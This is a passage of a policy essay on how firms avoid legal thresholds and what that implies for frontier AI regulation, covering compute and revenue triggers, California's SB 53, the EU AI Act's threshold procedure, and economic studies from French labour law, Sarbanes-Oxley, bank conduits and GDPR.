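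Whether a company abstained also depended on cost. In 2000, an investment bank began pooling the securities of many small issuers, and small banks quickly joined. The share of companies with such securities rose from under 10% at the start to about 80% by the end of 2005, partly because mergers removed companies that had none. The small banks' response fits Kane's claim that financial innovation makes avoidance cheaper.

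The Federal Reserve, however, showed more foresight than his theory might suggest. Regulators told Boyson and colleagues that it had allowed the securities partly because it feared that banks would otherwise issue a different kind that it liked less. The form of avoidance it permitted lasted 14 years.

The rule still had some effect even on the banks that took part, because most issued less than the maximum and the limit kept them from replacing all their capital with debt. But the 40% that abstained are only partly reassuring, because many of them would have held enough capital anyway. The banks that relied most on the loophole were riskier, did worse in the 2008 crisis and were more likely to need government money.

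This suggests that AI regulators should watch the developers whose plans conflict most with a rule. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results gains little by avoiding a rule that requires this, while one that wants to release models with few checks could gain a lot. But there are so few frontier developers that one such company could account for much of the risk the rule was meant to reduce.

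## The view that rules should work without accurate predictions

A regulator who can't predict which loophole a developer will use next can still choose a rule that works almost as well whichever one it is. People who take this view accept much of what Kane wrote about delay, and they judge a rule by what happens when its drafters have guessed wrong. For example, a duty that begins at 10²⁶ FLOP no longer covers a developer that gets the same abilities from 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a duty that applies to the developer as a company still does.

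Supporters have proposed three designs: regulating companies instead of models, making developers produce evidence that legislators can use to improve the law, and using compute thresholds only to decide which models to examine. California's SB 53 combines elements of all three.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball followed the 2024 post against compute thresholds with a proposed replacement, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They suggest that duties should begin when a company spends a lot on AI research. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also mention a hybrid in which a company is covered once it has trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP,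 but its duties then extend to all its risky activities.

Their main example of how model-based rules go wrong is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so it performed better with more compute at inference. Many people had expected OpenAI's next big model to use far more training compute than GPT-4 instead. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI whichever method it chose.

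A company-based trigger also avoids some questions about how to count compute, such as whether the compute lost in a failed training run counts twice when the run restarts, or whether all use of a model after release counts as training if the model keeps learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case is a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Legislators could answer any of these questions, but each answer would create another limit that developers could stay under. Under a spending rule, regulators don't have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The law can require a company to disclose at regular intervals any dangerous new abilities it has found in any of its systems.

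Regulators could try to avoid proxies by applying duties to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, or not to disclose them. This would be particularly harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, while it regulates medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a developer can let a rival steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, without changing any model.

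The weak point of this design is that a developer could divide its research among several legal entities so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick before. Courts can sometimes pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators have tests for whether companies are under common control. An attempt to split up a frontier developer would also be easy to notice, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

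This reply works well against sham splits but less well against real partnerships. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, defines an affiliate by control, so two companies that share research but don't control each other aren't affiliates. The affiliate rule also applies only to revenue. The statute defines a frontier developer as the person who trained the model, without mentioning affiliates, which may leave room for argument when one subsidiary trains a model and another sells it.

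A company could also get under the spending threshold by booking research as product development or customer support. This is harder the further the company is above the threshold. To get under $1 billion, a company that spends $1.1 billion would have to reclassify about a tenth of its budget, while one that spends $10 billion would have to reclassify 90%. Entity-based rules are therefore most reliable for the largest developers.

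Rules that apply only to developers that spend heavily are least useful if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. California's threshold already has a similar gap. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the threshold didn't cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

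### "Trust but verify"

Most of SB 53 lets developers choose their safety measures and then holds them to those choices. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". In their November 2026 guide to carrying out the law, Singer and colleagues present it as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that mainly produces evidence lets them start early while committing to little.

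The evidence comes from the frameworks and reports that the law requires of large developers. A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Employees can also report problems directly to the state. From January 2027, the state will publish annual anonymized summaries of the reports, which the legislature can use to decide what to change.

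The drafters didn't have to predict which safety methods would work, or how developers would train models in 2027. If a developer changes its methods, its old framework will no longer describe what it does, so it has to publish a new one and explain why. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

But developers can respond strategically to this kind of law too, by promising very little. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A company is also less likely to be caught breaking a vague framework than a precise one, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason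 to remove detail.

The evidence also comes from the companies it might be used against. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it compared all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also lets developers redact trade secrets, provided they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

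Supporters of the design can answer that it also includes verification, and that some checks don't depend on the developer's honesty. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends asking for two separate estimates of training compute. One is based on the hardware, so 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 30 days, would give about 10²⁵ operations. The other is based on the structure of the model. If the two estimates disagree, or if a model performs unusually well for its reported compute, the regulator investigates. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and getting usage data from cloud companies, although they doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand such data.

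California has so far enacted only part of the verification side, and its law still relies more on trust. Late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Moses describes two newer laws on auditing. One creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited, which Illinois will do from 2028.

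### Thresholds that only select models for testing

A poorly chosen compute threshold does less damage if crossing it has only minor consequences. Transformer described a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government restricts only those that fail. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to test it. Without a threshold, the rules would have to require testing from every startup or from no one.

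Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They suggest that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. At current growth rates, frontier training compute would roughly double between reviews. Alternatively, the EU could tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Companies would find it hard to keep their models just below such a threshold because it would depend on what their rivals did next.

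With a moving threshold, however, a developer could escape some duties just by waiting. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls it a "moving target problem" when newer models cause an older one to lose its systemic-risk status although its risks haven't changed. At current growth rates, a model that set the record today would fall below a tenth of the new record in about a year and a half.

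The EU's compute threshold can also miss models that pose systemic risk, so *Article 51* lets the European Commission designate models below it if their abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

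Raising or lowering a compute threshold won't help if compute stops being a good measure. Writers from Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which they think OpenAI built from it. Reasoning training and longer thinking raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%, and the reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the training compute. They conclude that simple updates to thresholds are unlikely to be enough. Legislators have not switched to another measure, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that attaches duties to inference. According to the Epoch AI article, however, the most advanced abilities should keep appearing where developers use the most compute. If so, compute can still serve as a first filter.

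### Who can change the thresholds, and how fast

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with the technology, but sets no date. Under the procedure reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Either can also take this power away from the Commission.

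The Commission hasn't used this power to change the figure, which was still 10²⁵ in the text in force on 27 July 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

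The formal procedure doesn't explain this delay, because the EU amended the AI Act itself in less time, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and the law firm's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the final regulation to 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Legislators can evidently move quickly when they agree on what they want, but the threshold could reasonably be lowered because training is more efficient or raised because staff is limited.

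California has the opposite arrangement. Its Department of Technology must make recommendations by a fixed date each year but has no power to act on them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final law dropped this. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A recommendation made by the first deadline, 1 January 2027, would therefore normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. By then, frontier training runs may be four or five times larger.

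### Discretion, uncertainty and capture

All three designs replace some precise rules with judgement. An official decides whether a model below the threshold is dangerous enough to designate, or whether two companies count as one, and companies may reasonably fear arbitrary treatment. The EU limits this discretion by giving the Commission criteria for designating models and by letting the Parliament and the Council block a change to the threshold. California's legislators limited it further by keeping the decision for themselves, which is slower. In general, the more closely legislators control an agency, the longer the agency takes to respond when companies adapt.

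Companies also need to know in advance which rules will apply. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows whether a model will exceed a threshold only one to three weeks before its main training run begins, and a threshold tied to rivals' models would be even harder to plan for. A spending trigger is easier to plan for, since a company can look up last year's spending in its own accounts. Some uncertainty helps the regulator, because a company can't stop just short of a threshold if it doesn't know where the threshold will be. But that uncertainty burdens honest companies as well as those trying to avoid the rules.

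Making rules easy to revise also makes them easy to weaken. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had already weakened SB 53 before it passed. Annual reviews give lobbyists repeated opportunities to weaken the rules. The people who understand frontier AI well enough to advise on such reviews also move between governments, research institutes and developers. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser (Ball) has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

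Supporters can reply that companies lobby over detailed rules too, and that publication lets journalists and rival experts notice when a regulator has become too friendly with them. The second point holds for safety frameworks, which anyone can read, but it is weaker for incident reports and assessments of internal use, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law. Outsiders will see only anonymized summaries of incidents, which may be hard to interpret when so few developers are involved.

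### Where the three views disagree

None of these designs works without any prediction at all. A spending trigger assumes that the worst risks will keep coming from companies with large budgets, a compute filter assumes that they will come from large training runs, and "trust but verify" assumes that legislators will act on the evidence they collect. These forecasts are much broader than a guess about which loophole a company will use, and so more likely to be right. Whether they are a better basis for AI rules than a list of loopholes, or whether Kane's pessimism applies to them too, depends on four questions:

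1. **Do firms' responses to rules follow regular patterns?** If firms have responded to similar rules in similar ways, drafters could estimate the size of a response as well as its kind. If each case was different, a list of possibilities is the most they can hope for.
2. **Were past forecasts of those responses right?** Regulators have little reason to give up precise rules if their estimates have usually been close. Large errors, especially errors in a consistent direction, would favour designs that can tolerate them.
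3. **Do AI developers behave like earlier regulated firms?** Most of the evidence comes from industries with many more companies and slower technology, such as banking. A handful of developers that expect their technology to transform the economy may care less about compliance costs, or more about delay.
4. **Can governments revise rules in time?** Filters and "trust but verify" depend on this most, and Kane's theory predicts that revisions will come too late. The EU's unchanged threshold supports Kane, while the speed of the Digital Omnibus counts against the idea that governments are always slow. Legislators may soon provide a better test in California, where, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the governor-elect has promised to start work on stronger AI rules in January 2027.

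## How firms restructure around legal thresholds and categories

Much of the best evidence on whether firms respond to rules in regular ways comes from legal thresholds, such as the one France sets at 50 employees.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose, purely for illustration, that crossing the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws costs a developer $10 million a year, and that each extra dollar of revenue yields 20 cents of profit. A developer that could earn $530 million in revenue would give up $6 million in profit by stopping at $500 million but save $10 million in compliance costs, so it would make more money by stopping. At $550 million, the lost profit equals the savings. A developer that could earn $2 billion in revenue would give up $300 million in profit to save the same $10 million.

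Staying below the threshold is therefore profitable only for firms that would otherwise fall within a limited range above it. The width of that range is the compliance cost divided by the profit margin, which here is $10 million divided by 0.2, or $50 million. If compliance cost $1 million, the range would shrink to $5 million.

Growth makes stopping at the threshold even less attractive. A developer with $480 million in revenue that could double it next year would lose $92 million in profit by holding itself at $500 million. We should therefore expect bunching among companies that are fairly small or growing slowly, but not among leaders.

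Visible bunching also requires many companies, and in a given year there may be no frontier developer that would earn between $500 million and $550 million without the rule. If no developers bunch below the American threshold, that will be weak evidence that the rule imposes little burden.

### The French 50-employee rule

In the years economists have studied most, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget. It also had to send the government detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts, and it faced more difficulty dismissing ten or more workers at once.

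Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated what these duties cost. They used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and concentrated on manufacturing, with about 200,000 firms. The raw data show bunching just below 50 employees. In a 2013 draft, Garicano and colleagues counted 416 manufacturers with 49 employees and only 160 with 50.

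Turning that pattern into a cost takes some theory. In most countries the number of firms falls with size in a regular way called a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France the line breaks at 50 employees and then continues at a lower level, as if some of the larger firms were missing. Garicano and colleagues assumed that the rule works like a tax on labour. In their model, the tax multiplies the number of firms at each size well above the threshold by

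τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ))

where τ is the cost of labour relative to what it would be without the rule, β is the slope of the line (about 1.8) and θ describes how output grows with staff. They took θ to be 0.8, which means that doubling the workforce raises output by 74%. The drop in the French line then implies τ = 1.023, a tax of 2.3%. With those numbers the formula gives 1.023⁻⁴ ≈ 0.91, or about 9% fewer firms at each size.

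The estimated cost and benefit of crossing the threshold roughly balance, as they should, for a firm that is indifferent between growing and stopping at 49 employees. Such a firm would grow to about 59 employees, and regulation would cost it roughly €13,900 a year. From company accounts, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the larger size would add about €13,500 in profit, after allowing for the cost of capital. More productive firms grow anyway, although *Why small isn't always beautiful*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research, notes that they end up somewhat smaller than they would have been without the regulation.

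In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2013) studied the same rule and found a much smaller cost. Their data, pooled over 1994 to 2000, also show a steep drop, from 9,916 observations of firms with 49 employees to 4,140 with 50. But they asked why any firm would have exactly 50 employees if the rule were a lasting tax, since letting one person go would save money. They suspected that much of the cost comes only once, when a manager has to learn the rules and set up the committees.

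In Gourio and Roys's full data, 2.4 times as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. Among firms that had previously had more than 55 employees, the ratio was only 1.47. They concluded that crossing the 50-employee threshold carries a one-time cost of about one year of an average employee's pay, plus a continuing payroll tax of only 0.04%.

The two estimates are relatively close near the threshold. A firm with 60 employees would pay a little under half of one worker's wage every year according to Garicano and colleagues, and one worker's wage once, plus a small amount each year, according to Gourio and Roys. For a firm with 500 employees, the first estimate implies a yearly cost of more than ten workers' wages, roughly fifty times the second estimate of about a fifth of one worker's wage.

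The two teams reached different results mainly because they looked at different parts of the data. Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost from the drop in the whole line, among firms with up to 1,000 employees. Gourio and Roys mostly fitted the dent around 50. They object that a power law fits very small and very large firms badly even in countries without such a rule, so the 2.3% may partly measure that misfit. Garicano and colleagues reply that firms which had already crossed the threshold still tended to get stuck at exactly 49, which makes little sense if they had already paid a one-off cost. Both observations seem right, and they suggest a mixture of one-off and continuing costs. Estimating the continuing cost for big firms requires knowing how many big firms France would have had without the rule, which nobody can observe.

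The estimates also depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Changing θ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the estimated tax from 2.3% to 5.9%. The 2013 draft estimated the tax at 1.3%. Estimates of the damage to the whole economy vary even more. Garicano and colleagues estimate a loss of 3.4% of GDP, assuming that French wages can't fall far enough to absorb the cost and unemployment rises as a result. If wages are fully flexible, their estimate falls to 1.3%, nearly all of it the cost of compliance itself. Gourio and Roys find that removing the rule would raise output by about 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same, and by far less if it could change.

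A chart is enough to show that French firms avoid the threshold, but economists with records on nearly every relevant firm still disagree widely about what the rule costs. A legislature drafting a new threshold doesn't have such records. The dispute does suggest watching whether an AI rule's costs are one-off or recurring. Writing a first safety framework is mostly a one-off cost, so a developer that has paid it has little reason to shrink back below the threshold. Illinois's yearly audit is a recurring cost, which gives a developer near the threshold a reason to stay below it every year.

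French firms also found other ways to lighten the burden. Just below 50 employees, average hours per worker rise from about 1,650 a year to 1,710, and investment per worker rises as well. Some owners apparently split their businesses, because the break at 50 is smaller when Garicano and colleagues combine the companies in each group. But firms that belong to no group also bunch at 49, so splitting can't be the main explanation.

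### Missed crossings add up

The arithmetic above treats each year separately, but a firm that limits its growth this year starts next year smaller than it would have been, and some firms that would have become large never do.

*Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studies this effect in Finland. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms paid a higher payroll tax rate if their capital depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their equipment and buildings) exceeded a threshold. The rate was about 2.5 percentage points higher for most of the firms affected. In the last years of this period, the threshold was €50,500.

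A simple model shows how a legal threshold can reduce the share of firms that are large. Each year, a fraction q of small firms becomes large and a fraction h of large firms becomes small. In the long run, the share of firms that are large settles at q/(q + h). If a threshold deters a fraction p of the firms that would have crossed it, the share falls to (1 − p)q/((1 − p)q + h). Suppose q is 2% and h is 8%, so that 20% of firms are large. If the threshold deters 18% of crossings, the share eventually falls to 17%, a reduction of about one in seven, even though the threshold stops only a few firms each year.

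Jysmä and colleagues estimated p by comparing how fast firms grew just below the threshold and further below it. Their main estimate is that the tax deterred 18% of would-be crossers, and other comparison groups gave up to 26%. While the tax was in force, there were about 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would otherwise have been, and the shortage extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold.

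Finland abolished the higher rate from 2010, which allowed a good test. Using only data from 2005 to 2007, Jysmä and colleagues calculated how many firms of each size there would be without the higher rate. Their results closely match the sizes of Finnish firms in 2011 to 2013. Accounting tricks don't seem to explain this, because depreciation follows a similar pattern in firms' audited accounts and their tax returns.

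The study also shows how easily an ordinary comparison can miss a strategic response. The standard method compares firms above the threshold with firms below it, before and after the repeal, and it yields almost no effect on employment. But the firms that the tax had held back were in the lower group before the repeal, and many moved to the upper group afterwards. After correcting for this, Jysmä and colleagues estimate that the tax had reduced employment, capital and value added by about 10% at the firms it affected. The correction assumes that the firms held back were otherwise like the other firms below the threshold, which nobody can check directly.

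So a threshold that today's leaders ignore may still reduce the number of companies that later join them. The effect is probably weaker for AI developers. The Finnish tax lasted more than 35 years, while California will review its definitions every year. A company whose revenue doubles every year also doesn't stay near any threshold for long.

### Staying small after Sarbanes-Oxley

Many American companies faced a new threshold after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's financial controls, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. Small companies protested that this would cost them too much. From 2003, the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. The public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors and controlling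 shareholders.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They compared exempt companies with companies of broadly similar size that the SEC already classed as above the threshold. The companies above the threshold had little to gain from shrinking, because until December 2005 a company could leave the higher class only if its revenue and public float both stayed below $25 million for two years. They then compared the gap between the two groups in 1999 to 2001, before the act, with that in 2003 to 2005, using 6,946 observations that each covered one company for one year.

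After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a public float below the $75 million threshold a year later, relative to the comparison group. Those closest to the threshold changed the most. Companies with a public float of at least $45 million cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also became more likely to pay cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

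Some companies seem to have tried to lower their share price just before the SEC's annual test, which measured public float on the last business day of a company's second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies released more bad news and reported weaker earnings, which tended to recover in the next quarter. The evidence on bad news is less secure than the rest because it comes from only 175 observations. Gao and colleagues also expected exempt companies to sell fewer new shares, but found no clear sign of this after controlling for other differences.

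They also could not tell why managers wanted to stay below the threshold. Some may have wanted to save their shareholders money, while others may not have wanted an auditor to look into their controls. The reason matters to a regulator because, in the second case, the companies avoiding the rule are the ones that most need it. An AI developer could likewise avoid an audit because of its price or what the auditor might find.

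Later research found the same behaviour at other thresholds. According to a Cato Institute brief (2022), American regulators have introduced three thresholds based on public float since 1992, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, and companies bunch below each. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used this bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. But they attribute only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies to these costs.

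The SEC's rule tests companies on a single known day, which invites them to adjust their figures for that day. California's AI law instead counts revenue over the whole preceding calendar year, which is harder to manipulate, although a company could still delay a large contract from December to January. The SEC's threshold is also hard to cross back over, which gives companies more reason to stay below it. California defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so on its face a company that crosses this threshold can't lose that status. The revenue test, however, starts afresh every year.

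### Moving the activity instead of the firm

Companies can also keep their size and move the regulated activity elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks did this with conduits, separate legal entities that bought assets such as loans with money raised by selling short-term debt to investors. Regulators required a bank to hold capital against the loans on its own books, but they required less if a conduit held the loans and the bank guaranteed the conduit's debt.

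Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found in *Securitization without risk transfer* that commercial banks used conduits to hold $1.3 trillion of assets while explicitly guaranteeing them. The banks designed the guarantees to reduce the capital they had to hold, and banks with less capital did this more. Investors could still turn to the banks if the assets lost value, even though the banks had moved the assets elsewhere on paper.

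When the crisis began, investors became reluctant to lend to conduits. Acharya and colleagues found that banks, rather than outside investors, bore most of the losses, and that the share prices of banks with more exposure to conduits did worse. The banks had concentrated risk with a technique that can spread it. Restructuring around the capital rule made their balance sheets look safer but left them with much of the risk and less capital to cover it.

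As with trust preferred securities, the banks with the least capital to spare used the loophole most. This is one of the more consistent findings about avoidance, and one of the more worrying, because capital rules are meant mainly for weakly capitalized banks.

An activity can also leave the regulated companies altogether. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so many banking rules don't apply to them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* that shadow banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks lent less where rules became stricter, and other companies took some of the customers, so no bank had to restructure for the lending to move.

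Technology was changing at the same time, with online lenders growing especially fast, so it is hard here too to tell how much of the change regulation caused. Buchak and colleagues studied four increases in the regulatory burden on banks, including higher capital requirements and a change of supervisor for some lenders. They compared parts of the country that these increases affected to different degrees, and found that banks retreated most where the burden rose most. Using a model of the mortgage market, they attributed about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

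In a later paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found that shadow banks replaced banks mainly in loans that a lender can easily sell, because they lacked the deposits to fund loans that a lender has to keep. A rule pushes an activity towards unregulated companies only if those companies can carry it out. By analogy, a strict rule on frontier developers could easily push fine-tuning towards small companies, which already do a lot of it, but would be unlikely to push the largest training runs there, since few small companies can afford them.

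### Changing the product

When a legal threshold applies to each product instead of the whole company, a firm can respond by changing the product. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier classes of car, so a carmaker could qualify for an easier target by making a car slightly heavier. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that Japanese cars bunched at the weights where the target became easier. It estimated that the policy had led carmakers to add an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of cars. The added weight worked against the purpose of the rule because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it also made the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash.

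Chrysler's 2001 PT Cruiser is a similar American case. The law set a lower fuel-economy standard for light trucks than for cars, and each manufacturer had to meet the standard on average across its fleet. The PT Cruiser was small but counted as a light truck, so it raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's trucks, allowing the company to sell less efficient ones.

These cases matter for AI because a few large carmakers dominate their industry, much as a few developers dominate frontier AI. A leading company may well adjust one of its many products to escape a rule, though it won't hold down its total revenue to do so. A leading AI developer might keep a cheaper model under the EU's compute threshold if that model was going to be close to the threshold anyway, but it would gain little by limiting its best model this way.

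A developer's incentive to keep a model below the threshold depends on the cost of bringing one more model under the rule. A developer that has already written a safety framework and hired people to test its models may pay little extra for a second covered model. A developer with no covered models would have to pay the whole cost for its first. So even with a model-based threshold, followers probably have a stronger reason to stay below it, though leaders have more models they could keep below it.

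### Who saw these responses coming

Most of these economists set out to measure responses, not to find who had predicted them, so the record of earlier warnings is patchy. It is best on what kind of response people expected. Gourio and Roys mention many reports in which French expert panels blamed the thresholds for holding back small firms. The panels made this argument before the economists built their models, but after the rule was in place. In the United States, critics of the Affordable Care Act, which penalizes some employers with more than 50 full-time staff for not offering health insurance, warned that it would discourage firms from growing. According to Garicano and colleagues, supporters of the act doubted that the effect would be large. Both sides understood what kind of response to expect but disagreed about its size.

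Kane's warnings about banks, which date back to at least 1981, cover conduits and shadow banks only in general terms, so a regulator couldn't have used them to decide which to prepare for. The Federal Reserve allowed trust preferred securities based partly on a more specific forecast of what banks would issue instead.

The Sarbanes-Oxley case is less clear. Gao and colleagues called companies' efforts to stay under $75 million a "heretofore unrecognized consequence" of the act. But they use "unintended" for any result that the regulator didn't anticipate or didn't aim for, so the word's appearance in their title doesn't show that the SEC was surprised. The SEC had certainly heard that small companies thought Section 404 too expensive, and could easily have expected some of them to avoid it.

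The direction of firms' responses was usually predictable from the rule. Firms held down their headcount, depreciation or public float when duties were lighter below the threshold, and carmakers added weight when the target was easier above it. Second-order effects were harder to predict. Someone who knew that banks would move loans into conduits might reasonably have expected the risk to leave the banks as well, but most of it stayed with them.

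Nobody in these cases is on record as having correctly estimated the size of the response before the rule applied. Jysmä and colleagues came closest, using only data from before the repeal of a tax to work out what Finnish firms would look like after it. But they did the calculation years later, and it depended on data about how firms behaved while the tax was in force. Their method could help an agency decide whether to remove an old threshold, but not how to set a new one, because no firm has yet had a reason to avoid it.

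The studies show which kinds of firms respond, but not which individual companies. Banks with little capital used conduits more, and companies with a public float just under $75 million cut investment more than smaller ones did. An AI regulator can therefore use a developer's closeness to a threshold, as well as how much a rule conflicts with its plans, to predict which developers will respond. Together, these might narrow the list to one or two developers, but they wouldn't show when those developers would act.

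## How new rules change entry, exit and innovation

French manufacturers and small American public companies stayed in business when the law gave them a reason to limit their size. Other firms respond to a new rule by withdrawing a product or never launching one, and those that stay in the market may change what they research.

The best-studied recent case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them, such as the right to have it deleted, and requires companies to have a legal basis, often consent, for using that data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Like the AI Act, the GDPR covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

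### A million missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number available rose to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by about a third in a year. Around 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. After that, the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

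Google publishes no full catalogue of the apps in its store, so Janßen and colleagues found them by following the store's suggestions of similar apps. They found only 44% of apps in the quarter of launch. Apps launched late in the study had less time to be found, which could look like a fall in entry. To correct for this, they compared the number of apps found from each quarter after the same length of time.

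It was harder to show that the law caused the fall. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in each of six distant countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues took this to mean that the law had affected apps worldwide, so they had no control group.

Janßen and colleagues relied instead on when apps left and which ones did. Of the apps that asked for access to sensitive data, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. Apps that sold things to their users, and so depended less on personal data for income, were more likely to stay. The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

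However, Google's own removal of apps may have caused much of the exit. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google announced in December 2017 that apps would soon have to meet a minimum technical standard, and then carried out the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple had been removing outdated apps all along, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, not much more than it had lost before.

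Google's clear-out would also explain which apps left. According to the University of Oxford researchers, Google removed apps that nobody had updated and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but dismissed them as too early or too late to explain the spike, and they didn't discuss the December 2017 announcement.

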